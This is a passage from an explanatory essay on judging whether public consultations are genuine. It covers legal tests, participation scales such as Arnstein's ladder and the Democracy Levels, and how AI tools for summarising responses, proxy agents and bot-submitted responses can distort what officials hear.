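The government repeated the last phase of consultation under the supervision of a former Supreme Court judge. This time the consultation teams had a mandate to agree to changes, and the government accepted that the cabinet could add conditions. The cabinet approved the pipeline a second time in June 2019. Four First Nations or groups of First Nations challenged the approval in the Federal Court of Appeal and lost (*Coldwater Indian Band v. Canada (Attorney General)*, 2020).

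The judges pointed out that the new approval included amended conditions that came directly from the renewed talks. Trans Mountain now had to study whether the western route was feasible and meet a deadline for a study of the aquifer. It also had to show the regulator that its own route was the best one, whereas officials had earlier indicated that the band would have to prove that another route was better. This is fairly good evidence that the First Nations influenced the conditions, because the changes answered specific objections and had not come out of the first consultation.

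It is less clear whether the pipeline itself was ever in doubt the second time. By then the Canadian government owned Trans Mountain, and the First Nations argued that this had predetermined the outcome. The Federal Court of Appeal had refused to hear this argument at an earlier stage, for lack of evidence. In its view, politicians' public statements of support did not amount to disqualifying bias, and the cabinet had a legal duty to decide regardless of who owned the project.

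That answers the legal question. The purchase is still relevant to estimating the chance that consultation could have stopped the pipeline, though it is far from proof. The court also reviewed only whether the cabinet could reasonably conclude that it had consulted adequately, which is easier to show than that another outcome was likely.

The judges said that the duty to consult gives Indigenous peoples no veto, so in the terms used earlier, this was consultation and not consent. They added that requiring perfect consultation would create a veto in practice, because opponents could prolong the talks indefinitely. Of the 129 Indigenous groups the government invited to take part, more than 120 supported the project or did not oppose it.

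After Canada's Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, Chief Leah George-Wilson complained in a statement carried by Indigenous Watchdog that the ruling reduced consultation to "a purely procedural requirement". Consultation can be more than that even when participants lack a veto, as the second bus council's residents show. But her complaint is strong wherever participants believe they are discussing whether to build something and the government is prepared to discuss only how to build it.

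### A check that outsiders can make

A resident or journalist can apply much of this without going to court. The first step is to write down the main choices involved and the dates on which the consultation opens and closes. Then there are six things to look for:

1. Signed contracts. Procurement notices, property records and council minutes may reveal agreements that depend on one outcome. A contract that the commissioning body can cancel cheaply leaves the decision open. One with heavy compensation probably doesn't.
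2. Committed budgets. If a published budget already counts the savings from closing a library, then keeping the library would leave a hole that somebody has to fill. A budget with money set aside for several options is an encouraging sign.
3. Public announcements. "We propose to close the library" expresses a preference, and "the library will close in June" sounds like a decision. Politicians often overstate their certainty, so announcements are weak evidence unless they come with details such as an opening date or a named contractor.
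4. A timetable too short for revision. Count the days between the closing date and the decision, and ask what staff would have to redo if most people rejected the proposal.
5. Options missing from the papers. Doing nothing is usually an option, and so is whatever similar bodies have done. A Haringey resident who looked at Birmingham's consultation paper would have found three ways of covering the shortfall that Haringey had left out of its own, if "some of each" counts as one.
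6. Officials without authority. Ask who at the meetings can agree to a change, and what sort of change.

AI has made the timetable harder to interpret. When staff had to read every response themselves, a decision two weeks after a large consultation closed showed that hardly anyone could have read the responses properly. Software can now summarise them in that time. But if the responses call for a different scheme, staff still have to design it, cost it and get legal advice on it, so the time available for revision is a better guide to whether the decision is still open than the time available for reading.

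It also helps to ask the commissioning body what response would lead it to choose differently. A written answer such as "we would keep the library open if residents showed us a workable way to share the building" tells people what they need to show, and they can later check the decision against it. If an official cannot think of any such response, the decision is probably no longer open.

These signs should not carry equal weight. A binding contract is nearly enough by itself to show that the decision is closed, while a missing option may be the result of sloppy drafting. The money spent on the consultation, including on AI software, is very weak evidence either way. Finding none of these signs is only mildly reassuring, because the most revealing document in Clifford's case was a private email that a freedom of information request might not have produced.

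### When part of the decision is fixed

Most consultations fall somewhere between fully open and fully closed, so it helps to list the choices separately, as with the flats and the trees around them. For Haringey, using the facts in the UK Supreme Court's judgment, the list would look like this:

| Choice | Who had fixed it | Could residents change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the national scheme | Parliament | No |
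| Keeping pensioners' support at the old level | National rules | No |
| Making other claimants bear the shortfall | Haringey's cabinet, before the consultation | Haringey was free to reconsider but did not ask |
| Protecting further groups | Nobody | Yes |
| Size of the cut for everyone else | Largely settled by the choices above | Only slightly |

Residents did affect the fourth item. After the consultation, Haringey exempted disabled people from the cut, partly because of the responses, according to the report to councillors. So although the consultation was unlawful, it made a real difference to some of the poorest people in the borough. Everyone else of working age lost 19.8% of their support, within the 18% to 22% range officials had recommended before the consultation began.

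The middle column matters because the commissioning body can change its own decisions but not an Act of Parliament. Haringey blurred this distinction when it blamed the government for a choice the council had made. A body that has settled something should say so in the remit, with its reasons and the date. People can then decide whether what is still open is worth their time, and may reasonably decide that it isn't.

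### Limits of the legal tests

The Gunning principles apply to public authorities, and even they often have no duty to consult. Lord Reed noted in *Moseley* that English common law has no general duty to consult people a measure may affect. The duty usually comes from a statute, a promise or an established practice. The Aarhus Convention covers environmental matters, and the duty in the pipeline cases is one the Canadian state owes to Indigenous peoples. A technology company that asks its users how its chatbot should behave is normally outside all of these rules.

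Courts also intervene only when a consultation has gone badly wrong. In *Clifford* the judge said the claimant faced a "substantial hurdle", and quoted an earlier ruling that unlawfulness usually means something has gone "clearly and radically wrong". Many consultations that no participant could have influenced would never reach court, if only because nobody has the money to sue.

Winning in court may not change much either. The Supreme Court ruled against Haringey 21 months after the council adopted its scheme. By then the judges thought it disproportionate to order a new consultation, so they declared the old one unlawful and left the scheme in place. In Canada, the First Nations won a new round of talks and better conditions, but the cabinet approved the pipeline again less than ten months after the court cancelled the first approval.

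A lawful consultation can also have no effect on the decision. A council may consult early, describe every option, allow three months for responses and read them all carefully, then make the decision it would have made whatever residents had said. Judges rarely need to find out whether this happened. The Supreme Court could call Birmingham's consultation papers fair without asking whether any response from residents would have changed the scheme.

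## Setting out how much power participants have

Even when a decision is open, participants' power over it can vary widely. A council can promise to read what residents write, to adopt it unless councillors vote it down, or to adopt it regardless. Organisers use several scales to describe such promises, and the best known comes from an article about American cities in the 1960s.

### Arnstein's ladder

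*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Arnstein had advised on Model Cities, a US federal programme to renew poor neighbourhoods.

| Rungs | Arnstein's name for the group | Position of citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Manipulation, 2 Therapy | Non-participation | Officials try to "educate" or "cure" them |
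| 3 Informing, 4 Consultation, 5 Placation | Tokenism | They hear, are heard and may advise, but officials decide |
| 6 Partnership, 7 Delegated power, 8 Citizen control | Citizen power | They negotiate, hold most of the seats or run the programme |

At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked a crowd to raise their hands for or against each part of a funding proposal, starting with a health clinic. An observer compared this to "asking who favors motherhood". In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's application for funds and won five of the 11 seats on the policy committee. The city's planners also had to settle any differences with the residents' organisation before sending a plan to the city council. Arnstein counts this as partnership, in which neither side can change the ground rules alone.

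Arnstein admits that the real world might need 150 rungs. The lowest two also depend on officials' motives, which are hard to observe.

### The IAP2 spectrum

The International Association for Public Participation, a professional body, attaches a promise to each level of its spectrum of public participation. In the IAP2 (2018) version, an organiser at the Inform level promises only to keep people informed. At Consult, it promises to listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the public's input influenced the decision. At Involve, it promises that people's concerns will be directly reflected in the options. At Collaborate, it promises to build people's recommendations into the decision "to the maximum extent possible". At Empower, it promises to implement whatever they decide.

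People can hold an organiser to a promise more easily than to a rung on a ladder. But the promise at the spectrum's Consult level is worded as if the input had some influence. A council that ignored everyone could keep that promise only by reporting that the input made no difference, and few councils would do that. A guide on the Landscape Partnership website notes that the spectrum covers only constructive participation and leaves out broken promises.

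The IAP2 Spectrum is being revised. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), a post by a consultant involved in the discussions, describes recommendations that a working group submitted in July 2026. Inform would no longer be a level, because one-way communication gives the public no influence. Organisers would instead start from how much influence the public has and what decision-makers commit to in return.

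### The Democracy Levels framework

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact scale, designed for AI companies and regulators but equally useful for a council. It was partly inspired by the levels of self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving is done by software instead of a person.

| Level | What the participants' process does | What the commissioning body keeps |
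|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The whole decision |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The choice of when to consult and on what, and the final say |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect by default | A power to amend or veto it, using a process or criteria fixed in advance |
| L3 | Produces a binding decision | A right to refuse only what is infeasible or outside the remit |
| L4 | Produces binding decisions, and starts automatically when a set condition is met | The choice of that condition |
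| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | No control over that area of decisions |

Moving from L1 to L2 reverses what happens if the commissioning body does nothing. At L3, a company can avoid an unwelcome answer by never asking the question, but at L4 it might have to start a process every time it wants to release a new model.

A level applies to one area of decisions, so a company could be at L2 for releases and L4 for the rules its models follow. A level can also apply for a limited time, such as two years. It doesn't measure how much the area matters, so binding power over only the trees around new flats is still L3.

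### Whether the commissioning body can keep its promise

Ovadya and colleagues ask three questions about delegation:

- **Integration.** Has the body built the process into its own work, so that participants get the information they need and staff can act on the result?
- **Ability to bind.** Can it tie itself to the result, legally and technically?
- **Commitment.** Has it committed to act on the result, and did it do so internally, privately or in public?

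Sponsors can promise participants more power than they are able to give. Some mayors in the Model Cities program spoke of citizen control, but no city could offer it because federal law required the city council's approval.

Ovadya and colleagues also work through an imaginary assembly in which 100 people advise the UK government on AI persuasion. It is a well-run L1 process with a weak commitment. Integration is good, because the remit fits an action plan the government is already writing and departmental staff observe the sessions. Parliament could make the results binding but doesn't. The government promises a public response, and says it will carry out the recommendations it accepts in principle as far as possible. The government largely decides how far that is, and nobody will know for years.

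### One consultation at two levels

Suppose a council wants a permit scheme for parking in a crowded neighbourhood. About 2,000 residents comment through an AI deliberation tool, which sorts the comments into themes. Forty residents chosen by lot then read the synthesis, question traffic staff and agree on a result. The council could run this at L1 or L2:

| | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning letter | "Tell us what the scheme should look like. We will consider your recommendations." | "Write the scheme's hours, prices and permit rules. They take effect on 1 September unless we veto them as described below." |
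| Result | Recommendations that staff turn into rules | Rules that staff can apply as written |
| If the council does nothing | The recommendations lapse | The residents' rules take effect |
| Veto rule | None, because the council can simply decline to act | A public vote within 28 days, by two-thirds of all councillors, and only if the rules are unlawful, lose money or block emergency vehicles |
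| Reasons | Whatever the council has promised or the law requires | A written finding on one of the three grounds, with evidence |

If 12 of the 30 councillors like the residents' rules and 18 dislike them, the rules fail at L1 because they need 16 votes to pass. At L2 the rules survive, even if the opponents have a permitted ground for a veto, because a veto needs 20 votes.

If the council had given itself a veto by simple majority on any ground, the 18 opponents could have blocked the rules. The process would still be L2, because the definition requires only that the process or the criteria be fixed in advance. Residents would still gain a little, since councillors would have to reject the rules in public by a deadline and could not let them lapse. But someone who hears that a process is "L2" should ask to see the veto rule.

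The definition of L2 doesn't include a duty to give reasons, so the council has to add one. The duty is more useful when the grounds for a veto are limited. At L1, "this is not the right time" is a complete answer. But if a council vetoes the rules because they would lose money, residents can check that claim against the budget.

L2 also requires more of the software. Ovadya and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine's group statements are not formal policy documents and cannot be implemented directly. Somebody has to turn them into rules, and unless the 40 residents approve the final wording, the drafter may end up making the decision. The rules for merging or rewording proposals must also be fixed in advance. Ovadya and colleagues rate Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI at L1 because it lacked such rules.

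### What a written commitment must say

Vague commitments tend to favour whoever already has power. The federal standards for Model Cities required that citizens have "clear and direct access to the decision-making process". Many mayors took this to mean they could limit citizens to giving advice, and Arnstein thought their interpretation was correct.

A commitment that residents can check has six parts. For the parking scheme at L1, it might cover them like this:

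1. The question. "What hours, prices and permit rules should the scheme have?" The council should also say whether "no scheme" is an acceptable answer.
2. What is excluded, with the reason and the date. "In March we voted to keep every disabled parking space, so you cannot propose removing any."
3. Who decides. This means a named committee or official, along with anyone who can overrule them.
4. The date of the decision. It should leave enough time after the consultation closes for staff to redesign the scheme.
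5. The form of the response. "By 30 June we will publish a reply to each recommendation, saying whether we adopt, amend or reject it and why."
6. What kind of finding would change the decision. "We favour charging until 8pm. We would stop at 6pm if residents showed us that evening workers have no other way to get here."

The council should publish all six parts before anyone contributes. If it waits until it has seen the responses, it can choose a standard they don't meet. Officials can't foresee every good argument, but the sixth part needs only an example or two.

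An L2 commitment needs the same six parts, plus the veto rule. *Impact of Citizen Engagement* (Rosa, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research centre, similarly concludes from interviews and surveys that organisers should start by deciding what impact they want, because support may erode if people can't see results.

### Whether more power is always better

Under IAP2's Australasian guidance, different levels of participation are legitimate depending on the goals, time, resources and level of concern. IAP2 doesn't assume that higher is better, although Arnstein's ladder makes that assumption natural. Ovadya and colleagues treat emergencies and clear existing law as reasons for a lower level. When officials choose a method, a chart in the Australian Government's *A Guide To The Right Engagement* prompts them to check whether they have already made the decision.

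The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a deeper objection to giving small groups binding power. If the 40 residents decide the parking rules at L3 for a neighbourhood of 9,000, everyone else has to obey rules made by people they did not choose and cannot remove. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020), she calls deference politically blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match what they would have decided themselves with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks representatives by tossing a coin. She argues that agreeing freely to defer doesn't solve the problem, since people could also freely hand all their decisions to a dictator.

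The 40 residents may have resembled the neighbourhood when they started, but they then spent several days hearing evidence that their neighbours never heard. If that evidence changed their minds, the initial resemblance is a weaker reason to expect their neighbours to share their conclusions.

Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that people often use their own judgement in deciding whom to follow, as patients do with doctors. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, a sample of voters met to study the question. Many at first opposed letting Parliament choose the president by a two-thirds majority, but came to prefer this to direct election. Goodin thinks other voters who heard about this change could reasonably have changed their views too.

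Lafont and Goodin disagree mainly about what counts as a good reason to defer. Lafont argues that believing a group will probably get the right answer isn't enough, because the answer the group considers right may conflict with one's own interests and values. A nurse who works nights might accept that the 40 residents studied parking carefully, yet have no reason to think they gave her shifts as much weight as she would. Goodin's Australian example also involves advice that voters were free to ignore, so it supports L1 better than L3.

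Another reply is to keep an elected body in the process. The blog post *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (Equality by Lot, 2024) suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so that the public can scrutinise a proposal before it becomes law. The council's veto at L2 does something similar. *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence* (Bächtiger and Goldberg, 2020) argues that if mini-publics may only inform public debate, as Lafont proposes, they will have little effect in societies where the media are partisan and people are polarised.

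Lafont's objection seems strongest when a small group takes a binding decision away from an elected body. It is weaker when a company hands a decision to a mini-public, because the company's users were already deferring to executives they never elected. The objection does not justify a council consulting residents and then ignoring them.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving to a higher level can bind the commissioning body to "a poorly made decision" if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if someone can manipulate the process. They suspect, for instance, that a participant using the Habermas Machine might gain extra influence by stating a very extreme opinion. Councillors who notice a skewed statement can disregard it at L1, but not at L3, where the statement becomes the rule.

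The quality of a process should limit how much power it gets. But the commissioning body usually judges that quality, and it can keep finding faults indefinitely. Of the first 75 cities in the Model Cities programme, only about 15 shared significant power with residents, and Arnstein reports that in all but one of those, citizens had to make angry demands to get it. A body that says participants are not ready for L2 should publish the standard they would have to meet.

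### Whether L1 can pass the test

Participants can have genuine influence without a guarantee that officials will take their views into account, as the second bus council's residents did at L1. Arnstein, however, called consultation on its own a sham because it offers no such guarantee.

Arnstein describes a case in Denver where planners assumed that poor residents, who were paying high prices in local shops, needed lessons in being better consumers. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The story comes from the programme's technical director, who had some interest in telling it. Still, it is decent evidence of influence, because the residents supplied a fact the planners had not known and the new plan followed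 from it.

Such cases may be uncommon. Roos (2026), in *It is a sham process with participation*, interviewed 75 residents of the Norwegian Arctic and identified ten forms of participation in local planning. Only two gave people a chance to influence decisions, and only on matters less relevant to sustainability, the planning's official purpose. The interviews cover one region, so they cannot show how often L1 processes fail elsewhere.

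At L1 the commissioning body can ignore everything participants say without formal consequences, so an evaluator needs more evidence from elsewhere. That evidence is a decision that is still open, an official in the room who can agree to changes, and a published example of what would change the outcome.

The body's reasons for choosing L1 also matter. The law may reserve the decision to elected councillors, or the organisers may never have run such a process. But a council that expects to adopt any lawful and affordable set of parking rules gives up very little by promising to do so.

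## Checking that participants' views survive the AI processing

In a large consultation, officials mostly see the software's synthesis of what residents said, so a view that the software drops probably won't affect the decision. This can happen even when the council has kept the decision open and promised to act on what residents tell it.

Suppose a view has a 50% chance of surviving the synthesis, and a view that survives has a 40% chance of changing the decision. If officials see only the synthesis, the view's overall chance of changing the decision is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%. If they also had a 30% chance of hearing a dropped view at a public meeting, the view would reach them 65% of the time and its overall chance would be 26%. Software that preserved every view would raise that chance to 40%. In the swimming pool case, a view that survived the synthesis had no chance of changing the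 decision.

### Choices made before anyone responds

Someone has to tell the software what to look for. If a council asks for a summary of "residents' views on the design of the new flats", the software may leave out a resident's comment that nobody should build the flats, because it is not about the design.

The UK's Department for Transport built a tool called CAT, which has analysed about 200,000 responses. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) explains that staff first give the tool the background to the consultation and details of each question. The background helps a language model with unfamiliar terms, but it can also make the analysis reflect the limits of the consultation's remit. The tool can also flag responses as irrelevant or incoherent.

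Officials then edit the list of themes. With Consult, the government tool described earlier, the software drafts the themes, policy staff approve them, and the software then labels every response with the approved themes. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) watched Scottish officials edit the themes for the consultation on cosmetic procedures. The officials split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into one theme for each, because they knew what information the decision would need. CAT's reviewers may also remove themes "deemed unimportant from a policy perspective". Removing such themes is often reasonable, but it lets an official delete an unwelcome view before anyone counts it.

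### How summaries lose rare views

Weinberg imagines 10,000 people commenting on a transit plan, 200 of whom worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summarising tool might fold their comments into a general "community impact" theme or drop them. Such small numbers can matter. In Haringey, under 2% of responses raised the alternatives that the council had left out.

Most tests of these tools report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the tool found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a reviewer finds themes A, B and C in a response and the tool finds only A and B, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. The testers then average the scores across all responses.

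The largest published test of Consult is the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), in which 125 people reviewed answers to a consultation on disability benefits. The table shows its main result alongside those for Scotland and CAT.

| Tool and task | Did reviewers see the AI's answer first? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAT, finding main themes | No | Found 75% of the reviewers' themes |
| CAT, finding main themes | Yes | Found 90% |
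| CAT, labelling responses | No | F1 of 0.75 |
| CAT, labelling responses | Yes | F1 of 0.93 |
| Consult, labelling responses (Scotland) | Yes | F1 of 0.76 |
| Consult, labelling responses (benefits) | Yes | F1 of 0.82 |

CAT scored much better when reviewers started from its own answers. Part of the gap may come from different consultations and newer models, but people also tend to stay close to the first answer they see. The 75% figure is therefore the better estimate of what CAT finds unaided. That figure ranged from 57% to 85% depending on the question.

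The same problem affects the benefits test, where both reviewers started from Consult's labels. The Incubator for AI reports that Consult agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with each other (F1 of 0.71). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two people who edit the same draft separately will often end up further from each other than from the draft. The result was reversed on answers sent through a campaign website, where Consult at first scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored 0.86.

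None of these averages is a good measure of how well a tool captures rare views. If a tool labelled 9,800 of Weinberg's comments perfectly and missed the theme in the other 200, its F1 would still be 0.98. The Incubator for AI also compared Consult's ranking of themes with the reviewers' and found that themes moved by only half a place on average. But it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, because small changes in a rare theme's count can move it several places. That makes sense statistically, but it would have excluded both the immigrant neighbourhood and Haringey's alternatives.

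The ranking of common themes can also change. Makinson and colleagues found that differences between Consult and its reviewers had a negligible effect on the rankings overall. But on the question they chose as an illustration, Consult ranked one theme above another by 318 mentions to 277, and after the reviewers' corrections the second theme led by 329 to 250. A minister who acted only on the top theme would have addressed a different concern depending on whether the corrections had been made.

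Consult also often failed to detect reasons that were missing from its list. In the Scottish test it labelled 47 answers "Other", meaning they gave a reason that was not on the list, while the reviewers used that label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, they replaced the label "No Reason Given", so the software had recorded no reason for people who gave one. Some of the reviewers' "Other" labels were mistakes or marked general disapproval. The reviewers said later that the software's first long list had contained most of the missing themes, which must have dropped out when the software shortened the list or the officials edited it.

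Human analysts also miss rare views. They usually build the list of themes from a sample, for which the Department for Transport recommends 100 to 200 responses. A random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one of Weinberg's 200 commenters, but if only 20 people in 10,000 held the view, the sample would miss all of them about two times in three. CAT could well do better, because it processes every response and searches separately for rare themes, called golden insights. In live pilots it found 90% of the 749 rare themes on the final lists, but reviewers saw its suggestions before finalising those lists, and the blind test covered only main themes.

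Weinberg wants independent tests to show that a tool protects rare and dissenting contributions about as well as human analysts do, and would bar any tool that fails. The developers of Consult and CAT were unusually open about how they ran their tests, but they were testing their own products.

### Tools built to find agreement

Some tools leave out disagreement by design, because they are meant to write a statement that most of the group will accept. Suppose the residents choosing between bus routes A and B all endorse the statement "Our town needs a reliable and affordable bus service." It represents everyone but gives the council no reason to prefer either route. The council would receive the same statement whichever route most residents wanted, so their preference could not influence the council's choice through the statement.

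*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several critics of the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimise, which data to train on and how to combine opinions already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart add that presenting political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. These critics all worry that people may endorse a statement without being able to trace or challenge how it represents them.

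The designers' main reply is that the machine does more than record the majority's view. Tessler and colleagues found that its statements included dissenting views, and participants can still criticise or reject the statements. This answers the objection that the machine ignores minorities, at least within a group of five. It doesn't fully answer Volpe, because a statement can mention a dissenting view and still be wrong for an official who needs to know where people disagree.

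A shared statement can give a legislature the common text it needs to draft a single law, which a map of opinion won't supply. But officials who receive the statement without the votes and critiques behind it cannot tell grudging acceptance from enthusiasm. Zaghouani's proposed design would require every statement to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming the conflicts that remain.

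Zaghouani also proposes a score for what a statement leaves out:

erasure = the sum, over all important criticisms, of s × (1 − m)

Here s is the importance of a criticism and m is how closely the best-matching clause in the statement resembles it, with 1 as a perfect match. If two criticisms each have an importance of 1 and their matches are 0.9 and 0.2, the first adds 0.1 to the score and the second adds 0.8, for a total of 0.9. The score could help staff find omissions. But software that measures resemblance may rate "close the road" as similar to "keep the road open", so someone still has to read the matches.

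### AI agents that stand in for participants

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where people can send an AI agent to deliberate for them. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It periodically looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough. It then writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The user may not know that the agent has taken part, but can later edit or withdraw whatever it wrote. Each week, the user gets an email about one of the agent's recent actions, which software selects for its risk of misrepresenting them.

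This could give some influence to people who would otherwise have none, such as a carer who can never get to a meeting. But users have influence through an agent only if its opinion would have been different had they held different views.

The early evidence is discouraging. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes on users averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of the latter. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is", even though nearly all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues think the language model's default view of a topic may be replacing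 the information in the agent's notes, but they have not shown this directly, and some of the users may have agreed with each other.

A commissioning body that uses such agents could check this by giving an agent notes with the user's position reversed and seeing whether its opinion changes. It could also ask users to approve each opinion before it counts, but this would take up much of the time that the agents save.

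Simulated participants, by contrast, do not correspond to particular people. A model predicts how, say, 2,000 residents would answer, and nobody can correct what it writes in their name. These predictions may help a council find confusing questions before a consultation opens. But in the formula D = f(X, C), they belong in C with everything else the council already knows or believes about residents, and X is empty because no one took part.

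### False responses and the vaping consultation

In October 2023 the UK government consulted on banning tobacco sales to future generations and on curbing youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care excluded 90,835 of them (76%) because it judged them to be automated.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath pieced this together from published reports and a freedom of information request. Their paper appeared in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), it is the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions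 on disposable vapes, a figure that a Swansea councillor quotes from a newspaper report in Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*

Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a blog post about the paper, reports that the false responses contained only multiple-choice answers. All but two answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions. Press reports called the senders AI bots, but answering three multiple-choice questions doesn't require AI. If every valid respondent answered the question about disposable vapes, counting the false responses would have cut support from 79.6% to about 19%.

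Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification or find out who sent the responses. Some of the excluded responses may have come from real people, since a vaper in a hurry might also tick three boxes and leave. But on the same assumption about valid respondents, support would fall to half only if roughly 16,500 of the excluded responses, or 18%, were genuine opposition. The department seems unlikely to have been wrong that often, given how uniform the responses were.

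The Department for Transport says it also used machine learning to find topics in the written answers. The false responses had no text, so they could not have affected those topics. That protection is disappearing now that AI tools can write the text. In 2026 the European Commission received nearly 90,000 responses to a consultation on tobacco rules. The French campaign group National Committee Against Smoking reports in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) that, according to a Dutch press investigation, an AI tool secretly run by the tobacco company Philip Morris generated a very large share of them. If real customers chose to send text that the company's tool had written, it is hard to say which responses were false.

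Officials can reduce the damage by giving less weight to the totals, since ninety thousand copies of one argument still give them only one argument to consider. Because people choose whether to answer a consultation, respondents don't represent the public even when all of them are real. The Department for Transport's internal guidance therefore recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" rather than exact percentages.

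### Whether reading the synthesis is enough

The fourth Gunning principle, conscientious consideration of the responses, dates from 1985, so it does not directly cover officials who read only a synthesis written by software. Ministers relied on summaries long before AI, and nobody expects one person to read 100,000 responses. It is harder to say that responses were considered when the synthesis leaves out a point and no official has read the original comments, because then nobody with any authority has considered that point.

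Official guidance on these tools is incomplete. The Department for Transport states that the human decision-maker remains accountable for any policy that follows a CAT analysis, but this does not establish how much that person has to read. The department requires staff to review the themes against a random sample of responses, and makes it optional to check how the software labelled individual responses. It expects those who write the final report to read some responses too, mainly to choose quotations.

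A reasonable minimum would be for someone who can influence the decision to read the synthesis and about 200 randomly chosen responses. They would almost certainly see any view held by 2% of respondents. CAT's reviewers took one to five hours per 100 responses, so this would take two to ten hours, which is a small amount of work for a decision that drew thousands of replies. They should not rely on the tool to pick out the responses it failed to classify, because Consult rarely used "Other" in Scotland. To find rarer views reliably, they would also need a separate search such as CAT's.

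### Testing the synthesis

A commissioning body can check a synthesis in five steps, and should let someone outside the project team do most of the work:

1. Publish the setup. This includes the questions, the instructions to the software, its first long list of themes, and the final list with a reason for every deletion.
2. Look for false responses. Report the results with and without any that seem suspicious, and explain how staff identified them.
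3. Trace each finding to its source comments. A reader who sees "residents worry about noise" should be able to open the comments behind it. A participant should also be able to start from their own comment and see where it went.
4. Let participants correct how the software classified them. Weinberg recommends showing people their category and letting them flag mistakes. To prevent floods of complaints, Zaghouani suggests a limit of three challenges per person in each round, with more for people whose views are poorly represented.
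5. Rerun the synthesis with a block of comments removed, then with the same block reversed.

Tracing alone isn't enough, because a comment can resemble a finding without having caused it. A model told that a consultation is about a new road may write that residents worry about noise whether or not any of them mentioned it. Zaghouani proposes "knockout regeneration", which means removing the supposed source comments and generating the text again. This is part of a blueprint that hasn't been tested yet, but anyone with the comments and the software could try it. Consult's code is open source, so outsiders could do this if a department released the comments with personal details removed.

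For Weinberg's transit plan, an evaluator would first run the synthesis ten times on all 10,000 comments. Language models give somewhat different answers each time, which is why the Department for Transport averaged its blind results for finding themes over five runs. If the neighbourhood's concern appears in five of the ten runs, its chance of surviving is around 50%. This estimate is rough, because a concern with a true 50% chance would usually appear anywhere from two to eight times in ten runs.

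The evaluator then removes the 200 comments and runs the tool ten more times. For the reversal, someone rewrites the 200 comments to say that the plan would *help* the neighbourhood, keeping the length and style similar. Removing 200 comments at random is also useful, because it shows how much the synthesis changes when no particular view has been removed.

| What happens to the concern | Likely explanation |
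|---|---|
| It rarely appears in the original runs | The tool is dropping it |
| It disappears on removal and turns into support on reversal | The synthesis depends on what these residents said |
| It disappears on removal but reads the same on reversal | The synthesis records the topic and not their position |
| It remains after removal | It came from other comments, the instructions or the model's own assumptions |

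Consult could produce the third result if officials looked only at its list of topics. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, says in its description *Consult* that the software rewrites topics in neutral terms if they imply agreement or disagreement. It analyses agreement separately, so an official who sees "effect on the neighbourhood: 200 mentions" also needs to see how many of the 200 were for the plan and how many against.

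The evaluator should choose the blocks before seeing the synthesis, and include at least one rare view and one that the commissioning body would rather not hear. The reversed comments must stay out of the official record. The search for fake comments has to come first, because a synthesis that responds to 200 real comments will respond just as readily to 200 fake ones.

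## Distinguishing support for deliberation from legitimising decisions made elsewhere

A council can use an accurate summary of residents' views to choose between options, or to show that it asked people before carrying out a decision it had already made. Suppose two councils buy the same AI deliberation tool and receive equally good summaries of what residents want from a new bus route. In one, the transport planners read the summary while they are still drawing the route. In the other, the communications office reads it after the planners have settled the route, and picks two favourable quotations for the launch.

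Many organisers both support deliberation and use it to legitimise decisions made elsewhere. A council that chose a route because of what residents said is entitled to say so, but it is a problem if the council claims more public backing than the residents' influence justifies.

Critics call this citizenwashing. Under the two-part definition in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026), the organiser creates the illusion of acting on behalf of a supposedly representative sample of people, and disregards any possibility of taking their input seriously. Participation-washing, mentioned earlier, also covers consultations that don't claim to represent anybody. An organiser who was open to even a few of the participants' ideas would not meet the second part of the definition.

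### Two panels on technology

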